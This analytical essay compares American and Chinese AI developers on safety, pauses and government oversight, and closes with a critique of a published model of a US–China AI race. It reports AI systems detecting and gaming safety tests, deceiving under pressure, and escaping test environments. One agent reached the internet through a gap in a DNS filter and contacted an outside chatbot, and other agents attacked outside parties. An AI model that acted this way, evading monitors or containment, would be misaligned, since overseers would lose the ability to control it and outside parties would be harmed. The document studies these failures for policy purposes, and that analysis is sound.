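Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the DeepSeek model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. *Global Times* is state-run and has an interest in publicizing this result, but Fangcun also published the model's failures. Its chief executive said the problems were common to large models.

Chinese models, like American ones, can now often tell when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the laboratory Neo Research found this in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the American level in a few months. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably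 fictional. Fangcun saw the same thing and warned that its results might not reflect how the model behaves in normal use.

### The escapes of 2026

The worst known failures to contain AI agents in 2026 happened at American companies, and the most serious, the July attack on Hugging Face, happened at OpenAI. OpenAI has the second-highest score in the index and, in the reviewers' opinion, the best risk assessment. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes from test environments, and that American models had hacked outside institutions. According to the American security company Frontier Security, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment built by Britain's AISI but did not try to attack anyone else.

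Counting incidents is a poor way to compare the two countries. American companies have more capable models, which are better at breaking out, and more computing power to run many agents. They also disclosed several of the escapes themselves, whereas a Chinese company might have had a similar accident and told only the authorities, or nobody. Even so, the escapes show that a company can publish a framework, hire outside testers and still fail to keep its agents inside a test.

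### Whether censorship teaches deception

Some people suspect that Chinese models are more dangerous because their developers train them to follow the party line. A model learns from its training data what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and further training rewards it for saying something else or avoiding the subject. This might teach it more generally to tell the people in charge what they want to hear. If it later acquired goals of its own, its practice in hiding what it knows could help it hide those goals too.

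There is good evidence that Chinese models are politically censored. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI also found that answers from another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. In an audit of DeepSeek, politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but was left out of its answer or reworded there.

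It is much less clear that any of this makes models more deceptive in general. That could mean censored models lie more often or that they lie more skilfully, and the evidence differs for each.

One 2026 comparison of open models goes against the hypothesis that Chinese models lie more. Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5%, compared with 46.8% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 58.7% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. But the two OpenAI models were the only American ones in the comparison. OpenAI released them about six months before GLM-5 came out, and neither was ever its best model. The smaller one also deceived more than the larger one, so the result may have as much to do with a model's size and age as with its country of origin. Some earlier comparisons found more lying in Chinese models.

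Concordia's monitoring used a better-known benchmark, MASK. The tester asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something different, for example by giving it the role of a company's spokesman. The model counts as dishonest only if it contradicts its own stated belief, so honest mistakes do not count. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Low scores are so common that a handful of Chinese censors could hardly be responsible for all of them.

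The best evidence on models' skill at deception comes from LieCraft, a game in which several models have to cooperate while some conceal their roles. Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o and then Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the best of the Chinese models. The ranking is consistent with more capable models being better at deception. These models are now old, but nothing in the result suggests that censorship made the Chinese ones better at deceiving.

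None of these comparisons isolates the effect of censorship, because each compares finished models that also differ in size, data and training. A direct test would train one copy of a model to censor, leave another copy alone, and see which lied more about unrelated subjects. An experiment on a different behaviour gives the hypothesis some support. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have generalised from the apparent intention behind the behaviour.

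A model that openly declines to discuss a subject, as American models do with requests for drug recipes, may learn nothing about lying. A model that learns to state a falsehood as fact, even when its reasoning contains the correct answer, is more worrying. Chinese developers probably differ in how closely their censorship resembles each case.

The DeepSeek audit is also mildly reassuring for oversight, because the model's reasoning still contained what its answer left out, and anyone monitoring the model can read the reasoning and notice the difference. If the authorities required acceptable reasoning as well as acceptable answers, developers would have to train the model to omit the censored material from its reasoning too, and the same training could lead it to hide other things. This seems a more realistic danger from censorship than censored models being unusually good at deception.

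### Nationality, distance, openness or culture

American and Chinese developers do differ on safety, at least in what they publish and in how well their models resist misuse. But leading Chinese companies also differ from leading American ones in other ways. They are behind in AI development, they usually release their models' weights, and different people founded them.

Distance from the frontier explains some of the pattern. A few months after American models, Chinese models began to recognize when they were being tested. Z.ai began releasing models in stages once they were good enough at hacking for this to matter. But distance doesn't explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai lack safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, when the best models in the world were far weaker than those the three companies had released by June 2026. At that point, the companies were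 about seven months behind in capability and at least 33 months behind in publishing a framework.

Developers have less reason to build elaborate safeguards into an open model if any user can remove them. TC260 notes that a developer also cannot repair every copy once people have downloaded the model. For loss of control, this is more serious than weak refusals, since nobody could recall or switch off all the copies of a model that turned out to have dangerous goals. However, outsiders can study an open model much more thoroughly, as Fangcun's chief executive points out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the OpenAI agents' attack because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the job.

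Mistral and xAI help test these explanations. Mistral is a European company that lags behind the frontier and has released many open models, and it scored lower than any Chinese company, so low scores are not unique to Chinese companies. xAI works under the same laws as Anthropic but scored two points lower, and the most obvious explanation is the attitudes of founders and staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) mainly separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from everyone else, which put xAI and Meta in the same group as the Chinese companies.

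Nationality does seem to affect developers' safety practices through the law. The reviewers noticed that American companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. Chinese companies answer to a regulator that mainly requires them to control content. This part of the difference could disappear quickly if Beijing made the framework's advice on loss of control compulsory.

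Averages across companies may also understate the American advantage, because the leader is unlikely to be an average company. Suppose an American company builds transformative AI first, with invented chances of 35% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, 20% for Google DeepMind, and 5% each for Meta and xAI. The American leader's expected score is then 2.23, compared with an average of 1.78. The same calculation can't be done for China because the index doesn't grade Moonshot, one of the most likely Chinese leaders.

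### Why present practice may not last

Companies' safety practices change faster than most forecasts of transformative AI allow for. In the seven months between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek's grade fell from a D to an F, and four months later Concordia published an outside assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned and could not veto. A forecast for 2030 based on the July 2026 ranking would assume more stability than the index has shown.

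Chinese practice could also change if China overtook the United States, since the state would probably be more involved by then. Its involvement could bring in the stricter standards that TC260 and its working group are preparing. It could also put the project under officials who wanted speed and saw no reason to publish anything.

Most of the practices in the index apply to models that companies are about to sell. Extinction risk depends more on what a developer does with its strongest system before anyone outside the company has seen it. There is little public evidence about this for American companies and even less for Chinese ones.

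No company scored above a D+ for existential safety. The reviewers doubted the techniques that the leading companies rely on, including attempts to read a model's internal workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Concordia's newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An American developer with a D+ would be ahead of a Chinese one with an F in research staff and testing experience, but both would still have most of the safety work to do.

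## Whether a leader would slow down or stop

The case for a US lead depends on the leader using its spare months for safety, and the case for a Chinese lead depends on the Chinese Communist Party stopping an AI it could not control. Nobody has yet faced either choice with transformative AI, but in 2026 companies and officials in both countries made several smaller choices between speed and safety. Those choices are a better guide to what a leader would do than general views about the two political systems.

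Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Leaders risk little by warning about AI, and they often aim their warnings at people other than their own engineers. A legal power to stop a project is more informative, although a government may hold it for years and use it only for other purposes. A decision that slowed somebody down is the most informative. What was delayed also matters. Keeping a finished model from customers does little about the risk that it turns against its makers inside the company, while delaying its training or internal use does more.

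### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused part of its work twice in the late summer of 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it gave two reasons for the first pause. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework labels "Critical".

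Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, though it fairly quickly restored limited code execution. It then halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many jobs involving Astra still had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring, which takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. The monitoring is ongoing, so over a year this could outweigh the two lost weeks.

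The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent in training was searching an offline copy of the web for obscure facts. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that when its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and reached the public internet. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it tested an outside chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. OpenAI's automatic shutoff did not work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The company had announced in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

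OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days by the count in 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), but the company gave up training the model that had escaped. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

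Both pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so they are evidence that a leading American company will stop for a while. But each followed a visible security failure, and to restart in October OpenAI had to close the gap and test its defenses again. It did not have to show that its models had the goals it intended. OpenAI went further when it held its largest run, because it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. That is closer to the decision a leader would face in the most dangerous case, where nothing has visibly gone wrong but nobody can show that the system is safe.

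### The calls to "pace the frontier"

By mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called on the industry to "pace the frontier", that is, to improve the strongest models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the two companies had also signed a joint letter on the subject and were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

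Anthropic's position changed several times. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a June post on Anthropic's blog called for a global pause in AI development. In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". These statements can be consistent, because a pause by every country is very different from a pause by one company, but they leave it unclear what would make Anthropic stop.

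The November essay also included Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others. Amodei presented all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

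This is the clearest case of a company giving up speed without an accident forcing it to, but the sacrifice was modest. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic allowed to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even with no progress for six weeks, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did at the old pace (2 × 46/52). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected much damage.

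In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts the strategy behind such steps, because a company that stays near the front to set an example also encourages its rivals to race. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future models inside the laboratories or halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a policy for its next generation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risks, and this is especially true of loss of control.

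### How much of the lead rivalry uses up

An American company that pauses alone can use only its lead over the next American company, not the full US lead over China. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are usually no more than a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months.

| Gap to the next US company | US lead over China | Share of the lead that one company can use alone |
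|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 7 months | About 10% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 50% |

On these illustrative figures, competition among US developers uses up between half and nine tenths of the American lead. The share would be smaller if those developers chose to match a pause by the leader.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far not stopped at the same time. OpenAI stopped in August and September, and Anthropic's delay runs from November to January, so at least one of them was always moving ahead. If both had stopped for the same six weeks, they would have held the frontier back by up to six weeks, provided that Google and others did not catch up in the meantime.

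According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has complained that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now propose common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed each set threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce this.

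They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system.

Amodei published his proposals a few hours earlier. He wants a law under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block training that ran too far ahead of safeguards. If the law applied to every leading American company, none would fall behind its American rivals by obeying. But the wait could shorten the lead over China by up to two or three months for each generation of models. Two generations in a year could shorten it by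 four to six months, which is most of the lead at the low end of Amodei's range.

### The US government

The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and competition with China has remained its main reason for moving fast. But the government has gained some power over AI companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Axios reports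 that the framework doesn't define which models count as state of the art or set a threshold for national risk.

The withdrawal shows that Washington can take a model off the market for 19 days against its developer's commercial interest. It is weaker evidence that Washington would stop a misaligned model. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and officials can use them without forming a view of an AI's goals. Withdrawing a finished model also leaves the company free to train the next one.

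Leading Republicans have responded to the question of whether to slow AI development by talking about China. Trump dismissed the September warnings as a conspiracy that pleased only Beijing. When a group of Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass safeguards, he replied that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, as CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports. That preference makes sense if someone controls the robots, but uncontrolled robots would be just as deadly whichever country built them.

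Two weeks after the "conspiracy" post, Trump hosted technology executives and unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads or senior officers of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes, though Trump called it "morally binding". The same day he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, and predicted that there would probably be no second place. A president who sees the contest that way has little reason to use a lead to be more cautious, unless he also counts losing control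 of the AI as losing.

The accord has had some practical effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord in November when it agreed to let four outside groups work with its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised evaluators on 12 September.

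State governments can also deter carelessness through lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A lawsuit comes after the damage, so it would not stop a superintelligence that had already escaped.

### The Chinese government

China's top leaders have spoken about loss of control more directly than Trump has. Xi warned of it explicitly in June 2026, and in July he said countries must work together to keep AI under human control, CBS News reports. In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment,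 called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Warnings from Xi and the party's journal may have more practical value than similar warnings in Washington, because a party official inside an AI company risks less by reporting a suspicious model if they have already named the danger. But warnings about shared dangers also serve Beijing's diplomacy. China has sought a larger part in writing global rules for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization. It is hard to know how much these warnings guide decisions at home.

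Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, another Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that the Chinese government regards the idea as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". The foreign ministry said of Amodei's September essay that such narratives "serve only to disrupt the process of global AI governance". A joint slowdown now would preserve the American lead, so any country in China's position would have reason to refuse. The refusal is therefore poor evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

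Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told CBS News that asking for a joint slowdown might not be the right way to engage Chinese companies and officials. Sheehan suggests that each country could instead reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This would require no trust, and it fits the argument that the party would control AI out of self-interest. However, it would not give either country more time, since each would still fear that the other was about to pull ahead.

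Beijing has more power than Washington to stop its own companies, and it has used that power before. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due. The compulsory security assessment for chatbots can also delay a product. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the new rules had taken effect. These examples show that the state will make its companies wait, but its concerns were finance, political control and forbidden content rather than extinction risk.

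Chinese regulators may gain more powers. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The standards would give regulators authority over the stages that matter most for loss of control if they cover training and internal use, but would add little to the existing assessment if they cover only products.

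Chinese courts have also made AI more expensive to adopt by ruling that a company may not dismiss a worker simply because AI can do the job. These rulings slow the spread of AI through the economy and suggest that the state will accept some economic cost to keep social peace. They do not slow the companies that train the models, and there is no public example of Beijing ordering one of those companies to slow its training for fear of losing control of the AI.

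### What Xi and Trump agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Wong 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). China announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the White House had not confirmed one.

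The second summit, in Washington in late September, had more definite results. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed them and said it respected Trump's wish to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Neither the dialogue nor the channel obliges either country to limit training, admit inspectors or slow down.

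The channel would be most useful if AI from one country caused damage in the other. Had OpenAI's agents broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Beijing would have needed to learn quickly that the break-in was an accident, not an American attack. Such a call might prevent a war, but it would reduce the risk from misaligned AI only if one government used it to warn the other about the systems themselves, for example about a training method that had produced a deceptive model. Before the summit, The Standard argued for going much further, with strict containment of self-improving models and compulsory outside audits, and cited earlier talks in Geneva and an understanding that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The September agreement included neither the containment nor the audits.

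### Reading the evidence for each country

| Country | Step | Words, power or act | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | OpenAI's August pause | Act that cost speed | Some training for two weeks, and the largest run for longer |
| US | OpenAI's September pause | Act that cost speed | Work on its most capable models for 11 days |
| US | Anthropic's delay | Act that cost speed | The start of training for one model, by at least six weeks |
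| US | Calls to pace the frontier, and the September accord | Words | Nothing directly |
| US | June executive order | Power to act, though voluntary | Nothing by itself |
| US | Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Act that cost speed | The use of finished models for 19 days |
| US | Statements by Trump, Johnson and Cruz | Words against slowing | Nothing |
| China | Xi's remarks and the *Qiushi* essay | Words | Nothing |
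| China | Planning agency's statement | Words that promise new powers | Nothing yet |
| China | Foreign ministry's rejection of a slowdown | Words against slowing | Nothing |
| China | Security assessment before release | Power to act | Public release, mainly over content |
| China | Court rulings on dismissals | Act that cost speed | Adoption of AI, not its development |
| Both | Dialogue and incident channel | Words, and a means of warning | Nothing |

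American companies voluntarily took nearly all the steps that have slowed AI development. Their record suggests that a leading US company will pause for weeks after a visible failure, and might do so without one. Nobody has yet accepted a delay as long as the argument for a US lead requires. Aschenbrenner's six months is more than four times the six weeks that Anthropic has announced. The US government can take models off the market and has done so, but its leaders cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow development, and a bigger lead would not necessarily change their minds.

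China's leaders seem to recognize the danger, at least in public, and could probably stop a company more easily than a US president could. It is untested whether they would do so over the risk of losing control of AI. Chinese developers have been behind others, with fewer dangerous capabilities to worry about and more to lose by waiting.

The American pauses are moderate evidence of restraint, while the lack of Chinese ones is hardly evidence at all, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that a given leader would stop for many months if it had to. An American company that would do so might have a 90% chance of pausing for a few weeks after accidents like those of 2026. A company that would not stop for months might still have a 50% chance of pausing for a few weeks, to reassure investors or avoid lawsuits. Seeing the pauses then raises the belief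 to 64% (0.9 / 1.4). Suppose also that a Chinese government that would stop for months has a 10% chance of having publicly slowed a developer by now over loss of control, and one that would not has a 2% chance. Seeing no such act lowers the belief from 50% to 48% (0.9 / 1.88).

### Whether a government would see the danger in time

A government willing to stop would still need to know that it should. The best evidence that it could know would be officials or licensed testers finding a serious problem in an unreleased model before its developer did. The June order gives Washington access to models up to 30 days before release, but a company may have been using a model internally for much longer than that. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment earlier, whenever a company began to train a leading model or use one internally. China's existing assessment has the same weakness as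 the American order because it concerns what the public will see.

Safety documents would help officials less than they might hope. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their strongest models. Eight days earlier, a model had escaped during a run for which the company had already written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. That case assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. An official who read it could have found every step reasonable and approved the run.

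A blind test would be more convincing. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not see the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Either government could repeat this with its own testers, giving them several models without saying which had hidden goals. China's testers could take part without publishing the results, though foreigners would then have to take the outcome on trust.

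A test of whether a leader would stop should also account for false alarms. Suppose that one in 20 advanced systems is dangerous, and that testers catch 80% of those but also flag 10% of the harmless ones. Among 100 systems, they would flag four dangerous ones and nine or ten harmless ones, so about 70% of their alarms would be false. A government that will stop only when it feels sure would ignore warnings from testers this good. If a government halted a project on a warning, found nothing, and still halted the next project it was warned about, that would be better evidence of its willingness to stop than any speech.

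The speed of a response is easier to measure. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring now pauses a run automatically if a model reaches the live internet, and that its control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But automatic systems can fail, as the shutoff did in September, when staff took two and a half hours to step in. Governments could run drills to measure how long a warning takes to get from an engineer to an official authorized to act. In China, it would matter just as much whether the engineer and officials who passed on a false alarm kept their jobs.

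The new channel between Washington and Beijing could also provide evidence. Wong proposes that a joint committee of officials and experts keep an agreed list of danger signs, such as AI systems seeking power or acting against humans, and that scientists have a safe way to share warnings about closed models. If China used the channel to report an incident at one of its own companies before foreigners found out, it would show that bad news can reach party leaders and that they will act on it even when it embarrasses them. A similar report from Washington would be weaker evidence, because American companies have already made several of their worst incidents public.

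## The published numbers and what they rest on

Many people have published estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, but very few have given separate estimates for an American lead and a Chinese one. The most complete attempt is *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2024). It uses a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the outcome, and averages the results. niplav wanted people who argue about a pause to put numbers on their claims, and was surprised when the results slightly favored racing.

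### Three choices and four futures

In the model, the United States can race China to transformative AI, let China build it alone, or try to persuade China to join a single international project. If persuasion fails, China builds alone. niplav scores the four resulting futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and surviving under the joint project is worth 1 on average.

| Future | Mean risk | Distribution of the risk | Mean value if humanity survives | Survival chance × value |
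|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | Beta(2, 18) | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | Beta(1.5, 6) | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China builds alone | 15% | Beta(1.06, 6) | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| Joint project | 2% | Beta(2, 96) | 1.00 | 0.980 |

A beta distribution spreads probability over the range from 0% to 100%. The mean of Beta(2, 18) is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. Larger numbers in the same proportion would give the same mean but a narrower curve. The Chinese curves are wide because niplav knows less about China's government and researchers. The standard deviation is about 14 percentage points for a Chinese win in a race and under seven for an American win.

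The post gives no argument for the 10%, which is meant to be a figure a typical reader would accept. niplav puts the Chinese figure higher because the alignment problem gets less attention in China and because discussion of AI in many East Asian countries is mostly about whether it is conscious. niplav did not go above 20% because Xi could impose caution on the whole country, China's education system favors science and engineering, and success at alignment may depend more on how hard the problem is than on how much effort goes into it. With less confidence, niplav adds that China's response to COVID-19 was more effective than the West's.

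niplav expects that China would be less reckless and spend more on alignment if the United States stepped aside, and so lowers the Chinese risk by five percentage points. The joint project would have no rival and would take about 20 years longer than an American developer in a race, so niplav puts its risk at 2%.

A commenter objected that the post assumes its conclusion by treating alignment success as not very responsive to effort, because races are bad in that they favor developers who put less effort into alignment. niplav conceded that success is quite responsive to effort in the model, since the Chinese risk is five points lower without a race and the joint project's risk is 2% instead of 10%. That undermines one of the reasons for keeping the Chinese figure as low as 20%.

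The risk in the table also covers more than extinction. The post defines it as the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of humanity's future potential, which could include permanent disempowerment with survivors. The calculation assigns every such catastrophe a value of 0, the same as extinction. The figures below count all of this risk as extinction risk.

### The same result by hand

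The simulation's averages can be calculated by hand because niplav drew the risks and the values independently, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, shown in the last column of the table. Not racing has an average value of 0.722, taken from the row for China building alone. The value of racing is a weighted average of the first two rows, and the post's figure of 0.754 implies that the United States wins about 53% of races.

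That is surprisingly low for a country that niplav puts a year ahead, because the model draws each country's date separately. The American date has a 70% chance of coming from an early group centered on 2035 and a 30% chance of coming from a late group centered on 2060. The Chinese groups are centered a year later. In 42% of draws, one country lands in the early group and the other in the late group. One of them then usually leads by decades, purely by chance, so a one-year head start hardly matters in those draws.

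The post does not calculate the total extinction risk, but its inputs give 14.7% with a race (0.533 × 10% + 0.467 × 20%) and 15% without one. Racing therefore lowers the risk by about a third of a percentage point. If niplav had assumed that the absence of a race reduces the Chinese risk by six points instead of five, racing would have increased the total risk.

Nearly all of racing's advantage comes from the values in the fourth column. For a reader who cares only about extinction, and so treats every surviving future as equally good, the advantage shrinks from 0.032 to 0.003, which is nearly a tie. The values reflect views about government rather than loss of control. niplav expects all governments to handle the distant future poorly, doubts that the winner's nationality will matter much in the long run, and gives a 35% chance that American officials would use transformative AI to seize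 power for themselves. niplav still rates a Chinese victory lower, with enough uncertainty that about one in 18 surviving futures under it would be worse than extinction.

The tie is fragile. If the other inputs stay the same, racing stops lowering extinction risk once the American risk in a race passes 10.6%. On the post's own scale, which also counts the quality of the future, racing loses its advantage at about 16%.

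In a footnote, niplav, who built the best-known numerical case for racing, gives a personal estimate of about 55% for the overall chance of catastrophe. A later comment splits it into about 60%, mostly from futures with a race, and about 45% without one. If the model uses those figures, with the 60% applied to a race whoever wins, racing is worth 0.40 × 0.88, or 0.35, and not racing is worth 0.55 × 0.85, or 0.47. These estimates therefore count clearly against racing. To make up the difference, survivors of a race would need a future about 38% better than survivors of a slower path, and the model's values make it only 4% better.

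### What a one-year head start is worth

The post acknowledges that drawing each country's date separately exaggerates the gap between the two, because both face the same uncertainty about how hard transformative AI is to build. A commenter suggested using one date for the United States and placing China a year behind it, give or take a year. niplav later linked the two dates in some way like this and reported that the results barely changed. That would be odd if niplav used the commenter's figures, which change the results a lot.

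| | Separate dates | China a year behind, give or take a year |
|---|---|---|
| US first in a race | 53% | 84% |
| Extinction risk with a race | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Extinction risk without a race | 15% | 15% |
| Value of racing | 0.755 | 0.821 |
| Value of not racing | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| US risk at which racing stops lowering extinction risk | 10.6% | 14.1% |

This version is the better argument for racing, since it shows racing lowering extinction risk by more than three points and doesn't depend on anyone's view of Chinese government. It has a different weakness, which is that the model assumes China is certain to win if the United States doesn't race. If the United States is reliably a year ahead, it might slow down somewhat and still finish first. niplav agreed with another commenter that a wider gap and shorter timelines could change the answer, because a country well ahead could use its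 lead for safety instead of racing as fast as possible.

### When racing lowers the risk

Three quantities determine all of these results: *a*, how much racing raises the chance that the United States is first; *d*, how much higher the risk is under a Chinese leader than under an American one; and *r*, how much racing adds to the risk under either leader.

Suppose that without a race the United States is first with probability *p*, and that its risk is then *R*. The overall risk is

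*R* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With a race, the probability that the United States is first rises to *p* + *a*, and both countries' risks rise by *r*. The overall risk becomes

*R* + *r* + (1 − *p* − *a*)*d*.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *r* − *ad*, so racing lowers extinction risk only if *a* × *d* is greater than *r*. In niplav's model, *a* is 0.533, *d* is ten points and *r* is five points, so racing removes 5.3 points of risk and adds five.

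The same five-point cost of racing can lead to opposite conclusions, as two invented cases show.

| | Slowing gives up the lead | Slowing costs little of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US is first, without and with a race | 30%, 80% | 60%, 80% |
| US risk, without and with a race | 10%, 15% | 10%, 15% |
| Chinese risk, without and with a race | 30%, 35% | 20%, 25% |
| *a* × *d* | 0.5 × 20 = 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 points |
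| Overall risk without a race | 24% | 14% |
| Overall risk with a race | 19% | 17% |

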